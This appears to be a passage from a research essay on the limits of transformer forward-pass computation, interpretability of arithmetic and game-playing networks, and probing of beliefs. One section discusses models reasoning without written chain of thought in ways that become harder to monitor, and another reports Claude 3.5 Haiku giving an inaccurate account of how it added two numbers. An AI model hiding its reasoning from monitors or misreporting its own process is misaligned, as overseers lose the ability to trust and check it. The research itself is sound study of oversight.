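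These theorems are about what a transformer could do with some choice of parameters, which training may not find. They are also about inputs of unlimited length. A later paper by Merrill and Sabharwal, *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* (2025), shows that a transformer can follow the cups in one pass if its number of layers can grow with the logarithm of the input's length. The base-2 logarithm of a million is about 20, so a real network with a hundred layers might be deep enough for every input it receives.

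For a particular network, counting steps is more useful. In *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) break a network's computation into operations on at most two numbers and find the longest chain in which each operation needs the previous result. Adding eight numbers, for example, counts as three steps, because a circuit can add them in pairs, add the four sums in pairs, and then add the last two totals. The longest chain in one pass is at most 11,662 steps for Google's Gemma 3 27B and at most 4,490 for the 1-billion-parameter version. These are upper bounds because a shorter circuit might compute the same function.

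The usual fast primality test has too many successive steps to fit. For a 617-digit number, it needs about two thousand squarings, one after another. The number fills about 64 blocks of 32 bits, and every block of the result depends on all of them, so each squaring takes at least six steps if each operation combines two blocks. The whole test therefore takes at least about 12,000 steps, and a realistic circuit would need several times as many. Factoring by trial division doesn't fit either. The divisions could all happen at once, but there would be too many of them, about 10³⁰⁸.

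Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* gives a simple estimate for standard transformers:

layers × (4⌈log₂ *d*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *n*⌉ + 17),

where *d* is the number of activations per token at each layer, *n* is the number of tokens, and ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. With 80 layers, 8,192 activations and 131,072 tokens, that is 80 × (52 + 17 + 17), or 6,880 steps. The length of the input hardly matters, since doubling it adds one step per layer.

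By this measure, no open model that reasons in ordinary text exceeds 17,000 steps. A looped transformer, which runs the same layers several times before producing a token, multiplies its depth by the number of loops. A model that passes its activations directly to the next step instead of producing a token also multiplies its depth.

What counts as one pass is also unclear for some models. DiffusionGemma drafts a whole passage and revises it over as many as 48 steps. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) puts the model's longest chain of operations at no more than 23,571 if the intermediate drafts count as readable text, and 608,016 if they don't. A researcher who says such a model could not have computed something by the time a probe read its activations has to specify how many revisions the model had made by then.

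### A table can answer any finite set of questions

None of these limits applies to a single answer or to any finite list of answers. Aaronson illustrates this with conversation. People decide whether someone is conscious after exchanging a limited amount of information, certainly less than 10²⁰ bits, so one could imagine a table of every possible conversation up to that length, with a suitable reply to each. The table would not fit in the observable universe, but it would be finite, so a computer could in principle converse like a person by looking up replies. Since the task is computable, anyone who thinks that computers can't do it has to argue from the resources they would need.

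A circuit can also look up every answer in a table, for inputs of any fixed length. This takes few steps in sequence, but the number of entries grows exponentially with the input length. TC⁰ therefore limits the number of gates, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider only circuits whose size is polynomial in the network's number of parameters.

A memorized table is a realistic explanation only if the range of questions is small enough. A table marking which numbers from 101 to 200 are prime needs a hundred entries. There are about half a million additions of two whole numbers with a sum of 1,000 or less, and a model with eight billion parameters could store all the answers. A complete table for products of two primes of the size used in the factoring test would be too large to store.

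The physicist Roger Penrose objected that a computer could just as well contain a list of false theorems, so a table does not explain how anyone tells true mathematical statements from false ones. Aaronson considers this a retreat from tests of what a machine can do to "murkier internal criteria". He argues that if we have to look inside the machine anyway, computability theory was never the issue. Looking inside is practical for neural networks, and several research groups have done it to find out whether networks calculate, look up or approximate their answers.

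### Arithmetic from partial rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how four language models answer short problems such as "226 − 68 =". In Llama 3 8B, the numbers and answers ran from 0 to 1,000, and each was a single token. To find the components that mattered most, they gave the model one problem, replaced one component's activations with those from another problem, and measured how the probabilities of the two answers changed. The model kept 96% of its performance when they replaced the activations of all the other components with averages.

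A linear probe could read the answer accurately only at the last token and from the middle layers onward. Because this doesn't show how the model found the answer, Nikankin and colleagues also looked at individual neurons. A neuron is a single number inside a layer that, when active, adds a fixed pattern to the activations. About 200 neurons in each of the 16 later layers were enough for high performance on a given operation.

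Most of these neurons followed simple rules. One became active for subtractions with a result between 150 and 180, and raised the scores of answers in that range. Others responded to properties such as whether the first number was even. An automatic procedure matched 91% of the 3,200 most important neurons for each operation to a rule people could recognise.

Several weak rules can together determine an answer. Suppose one rule favours results from 150 to 180, another favours results ending in 8, and a third favours results that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158, 168 and 178 fit the first two rules, and of these only 158 fits the third.

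To confirm that the model depended on these rules, the researchers switched off all the neurons that implemented one of them. Accuracy on problems to which the rule applied fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from 95%, and it fell less on other problems. In Pythia-6.9B, they also switched off 25 neurons per layer, chosen from all the rules that applied to a given problem, and accuracy fell close to zero at every stage of training they examined. It fell much less when they chose neurons at random from the same set of important neurons.

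Nikankin and colleagues conclude that the models neither follow a general method nor memorise individual sums. They had expected the model to fail on problems to which too few rules applied, but on average more of these neurons applied to the problems it got wrong. Together, the neurons gave slightly less support to the right answer on those problems.

The study has two important limits. People chose the types of rules, so the procedure could miss a method nobody would think of. The models also process each number as a single token, which makes the school method of adding column by column hard to use. A model that processed digits separately might work differently.

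Later evidence from other models is consistent with this. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path estimated the sum, and another used the 6 and the 9 to determine that it ends in 5. When asked how it had found the answer, the model instead described carrying the one. The experiments with parasite features also support this view, since Llama 3.1 8B could add almost as well without the two dimensions that had seemed to record a carry.

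### Looking ahead in chess, and a blind spot in Go

Networks don't always rely on such shallow rules. The network in Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess program, can propose a move in one forward pass, without an external search through possible continuations. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, found that it still looks ahead to future moves.

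They used tactical puzzles that had a single best line of play and were hard to judge without thinking ahead. This serves the same purpose as testing the prime rule only on the 28 numbers that pass it. The network keeps separate activations for each square of the board, and changing the activations for the squares of certain future moves had an unusually large effect on its choice of move. Some of its components carried information between the squares of later and earlier moves. In positions where the network had found a single best line, a simple probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy.

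The effects of changing the activations show that the network uses this information. Cruz (2025) extended the analysis in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* and found that the network can process positions up to seven moves ahead and more than one line of play. The extent to which it does this varies greatly from position to position.

A network may look ahead and still not follow the result. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) examines puzzles that the same network "forgets", and finds that learned preferences for certain moves override the look-ahead, rather than the look-ahead itself failing. So a probe might read the winning move from the network's activations in a position where the network plays another move. The probe would have found a computed answer, but that answer did not determine the network's move.

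In Go programs, by contrast, a judgment that is almost always right turns out to depend on a shortcut. Go players surround territory and capture connected groups of stones by filling every empty point next to them. Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues reported in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) that they had trained an opponent to beat KataGo, a program much stronger than any human, in more than 97% of games. The opponent did not play Go well. Its most effective trick was to get KataGo to form a ring-shaped group, then surround it. KataGo did not treat the group as in danger until it was too late to save it. Human experts could learn the trick and win without a computer's help.

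Ordinary games were unlikely to reveal this weakness, because such rings rarely occur in them. A matched test would compare two groups equally close to capture, one forming a ring and one not. A plausible explanation is that the network counts a group's empty neighbouring points by passing information from stone to stone, and counts some of them again when the stones form a ring.

This weakness has also proved hard to fix. In *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), Tom Tseng and colleagues tried training on such positions, repeated rounds of training against new opponents, and a different type of network. Some of these defences stopped the known attacks, but newly trained opponents beat every defence. Correcting the errors that testers have found therefore doesn't show that a network has replaced its shortcut with a general method.

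### Credences shaped by the architecture

Shortcuts can also affect credences. Some researchers train small transformers on symbols from a *hidden Markov model*, a process that moves randomly between unseen states and produces a symbol at each step. The ideal observer has credences for the hidden states and updates them by Bayes' rule after every symbol. *Transformers represent belief state geometry in their residual stream* (2024) found that a linear map could recover these credences from a trained network's activations.

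However, exact updating is serial, because each step starts from the result of the last, whereas a transformer processes many symbols in parallel. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues, 2025) found that the networks carry out a partial version of Bayesian updating that suits this parallel design. The researchers added the limits of attention to the equations for ideal prediction, and could then predict in detail how the network would represent its intermediate results.

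This example shows how a parallel method can differ from exact updating. A machine is in state A or B, and both are equally likely at first. It stays in the same state 90% of the time, and prints a 1 with probability 0.6 in A and 0.4 in B.

- **Exact updating.** After one 1, the credence in A is 0.6. It drifts to 0.58 as the machine may have changed state, and a second 1 raises it to 0.674.
- **A parallel shortcut.** Each 1 separately adds 0.1 to a starting value of 0.5, and its effect shrinks by a fifth at every step. After two 1s the result is 0.5 + 0.08 + 0.1, or 0.68.

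The two methods give almost the same credences here. But after ten 1s in a row, exact updating gives 0.82 and the shortcut gives 0.95. If a researcher knew only that the readings were close to the ideal credences on typical sequences, they could not tell which method the network used. Testing it on long runs would distinguish the two methods, as testing on matched pairs distinguishes the rules for primes.

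A network can have credences even if it updates them only approximately, just as it can if they are only approximately coherent. But the results imply that a probe should be judged against the network's own credence rather than the ideal one. If the network's credence after ten 1s is 0.95, a probe that reads 0.82 is giving the ideal observer's credence instead of the network's.

### How much models now solve without writing

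Recent measurements have changed estimates of what models can do without a chain of thought. *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues) tested 14 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.5 in 2026, on 43 sets of questions that they had to answer without first writing any reasoning. For each model, the paper estimated how long a person with a calculator, pencil and paper would typically need for a question that the model gets right half the time.

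The figure for GPT-5.5 was about three minutes. The figure has doubled roughly once a year since 2019, though the 95% confidence interval for the doubling time is 167 to 691 days. Some questions test factual recall, so memory explains part of the result. For many questions, Claude estimated how long a person would take.

A newer model has gone much further, at least in mathematics. The UK's AI Security Institute published Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026). According to a news report on the study, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without written working. The best figure for earlier models was about six minutes. These figures can't be compared directly with those of Ward and colleagues, who used many subjects besides mathematics.

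In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of such gains at OpenAI. They found that models reason better without visible text when initial training has made them better at predicting text, and that some architecture changes also help. If so, the ability should keep growing as developers train better models, even if nobody aims for it.

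The gains don't seem to require much deeper networks. After reports that Astra uses a looped design, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that current frontier models, including Astra, have a depth of computation within a factor of two of GPT-4's, according to 华尔街见闻's *万字详解GPT-6 Astra，Sebastian Raschka带你读懂循环Transformer与隐藏的思维链*. Redwood Research thinks greater depth may still have helped make Astra's reasoning harder to monitor, and notes that even a doubling equals years of ordinary growth. But doubling the depth would not by itself explain a jump from six minutes to 40, so earlier models probably left much of their available depth unused.

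This affects the senses of "cannot efficiently compute" differently. A claim that a particular model can't answer without writing rests on a measurement that may be out of date within months, so a researcher should repeat the measurement on the model they are probing, with the same family of questions. A claim that no known method fits in a forward pass rests on counting steps, and changes only with a new method or a deeper network. The measurements provide no evidence about whether an efficient method exists.

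They also give little reason to expect a network to factor large numbers. A person with a calculator who needs ten seconds per division could try the first 240 primes, up to 1,511, in 40 minutes. That is enough to factor any number up to about 2.3 million. A 617-digit number is far beyond any such extrapolation. Minutes are also only a rough guide to the amount of computation, since a student may spend half an hour looking for an idea that the model learned in training. Many answers are also longer than one token, which gives the model additional passes even when it writes no reasoning.

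The measurements matter a great deal for claims such as "1591 is divisible by 43". A few years ago, a researcher could reasonably assume that a model had not worked out whether such a claim was true before it started writing. A researcher who assumes this about a current model could mistake a computed answer for one based on a cue.

### Can rules of thumb add up to a belief?

A person can believe something without following an exact procedure to reach it. People judge whether a face is friendly or a sentence is grammatical by combining many cues, and they believe the result. Soysal's account allows this, since it does not restrict the methods an agent may use. On that view, Llama 3 believes that 226 − 68 is 158 if it is ready to act on the answer, however many partial rules produced it.

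There is also no clear line between a collection of rules and a method. Each of the six divisions in the table is a separate rule that leaves many numbers undecided, but together they correctly decide whether any number from 101 to 200 is prime. The school method of subtraction likewise begins with a memorised fact about last digits. The exact test differs from the rule of thumb because its rules cover every case in the range, regardless of how many rules there are.

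Llama combines its rules much as Bayes' rule combines independent pieces of evidence, by multiplying odds. Each active neuron adds to the scores of certain answers, which multiplies the odds of those answers relative to others. If five independent rules each favour 158 over 168 by three to one, the combined odds are 3⁵, or 243 to 1. But the rules are often not independent. If two rules respond to nearly the same range of results, the model would count the same evidence twice and be too confident.

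The case against calling a rule of thumb's result a belief is that the rule may track something other than what the belief is supposed to be about. If a network's state for "143 is prime" depends only on whether 143 is divisible by 2, 3 or 5, it carries the same information as "143 is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5", which is true. It seems arbitrary to say that the network has a false belief about primes rather than a true one about three divisors. Similarly, perhaps KataGo never judged its ring of stones to be safe, and only registered a count that usually accompanies safety.

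A network might also produce the right answer without representing the proposition. Llama's neurons raise the scores of tokens, so their combined effect could be only to raise the score of 158. If the model believed that 226 − 68 is 158, it should also be able to use that belief in questions whose answer isn't 158, such as whether 68 + 150 is less than 226. Nikankin and colleagues did not test this.

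The objection about content is serious, but it would apply to people too. If someone tries the same three divisions, finds no divisor, and concludes that 143 is prime, we still say they have a false belief about primes, because they would change their mind on learning that 11 × 13 = 143. They treat the failed divisions as one piece of evidence about whether 143 is prime, and they accept other evidence as well.

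Researchers can run the same check on a network by putting "11 × 13 = 143" in the prompt before the claim that 143 is prime and seeing whether the state changes. If it does, and the model's answers change with it, the state plausibly represents primality, and the three divisions were only weak evidence that the number is prime. If the state doesn't change, it probably records only the outcome of the divisions. A control prompt should mention 11 and 13 in connection with some other number, to test whether the state changes merely because those numbers appear.

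In the factoring test, the experimenter would give the model both primes of a product whose size suggests the wrong last digit for the smaller prime, such as 3 when the prime ends in 7. A state that represented the digit would indicate 7. A state that recorded size would still indicate 3, and it would be a mistake to call it a belief about the digit, even if it had been right for 90% of the earlier products.
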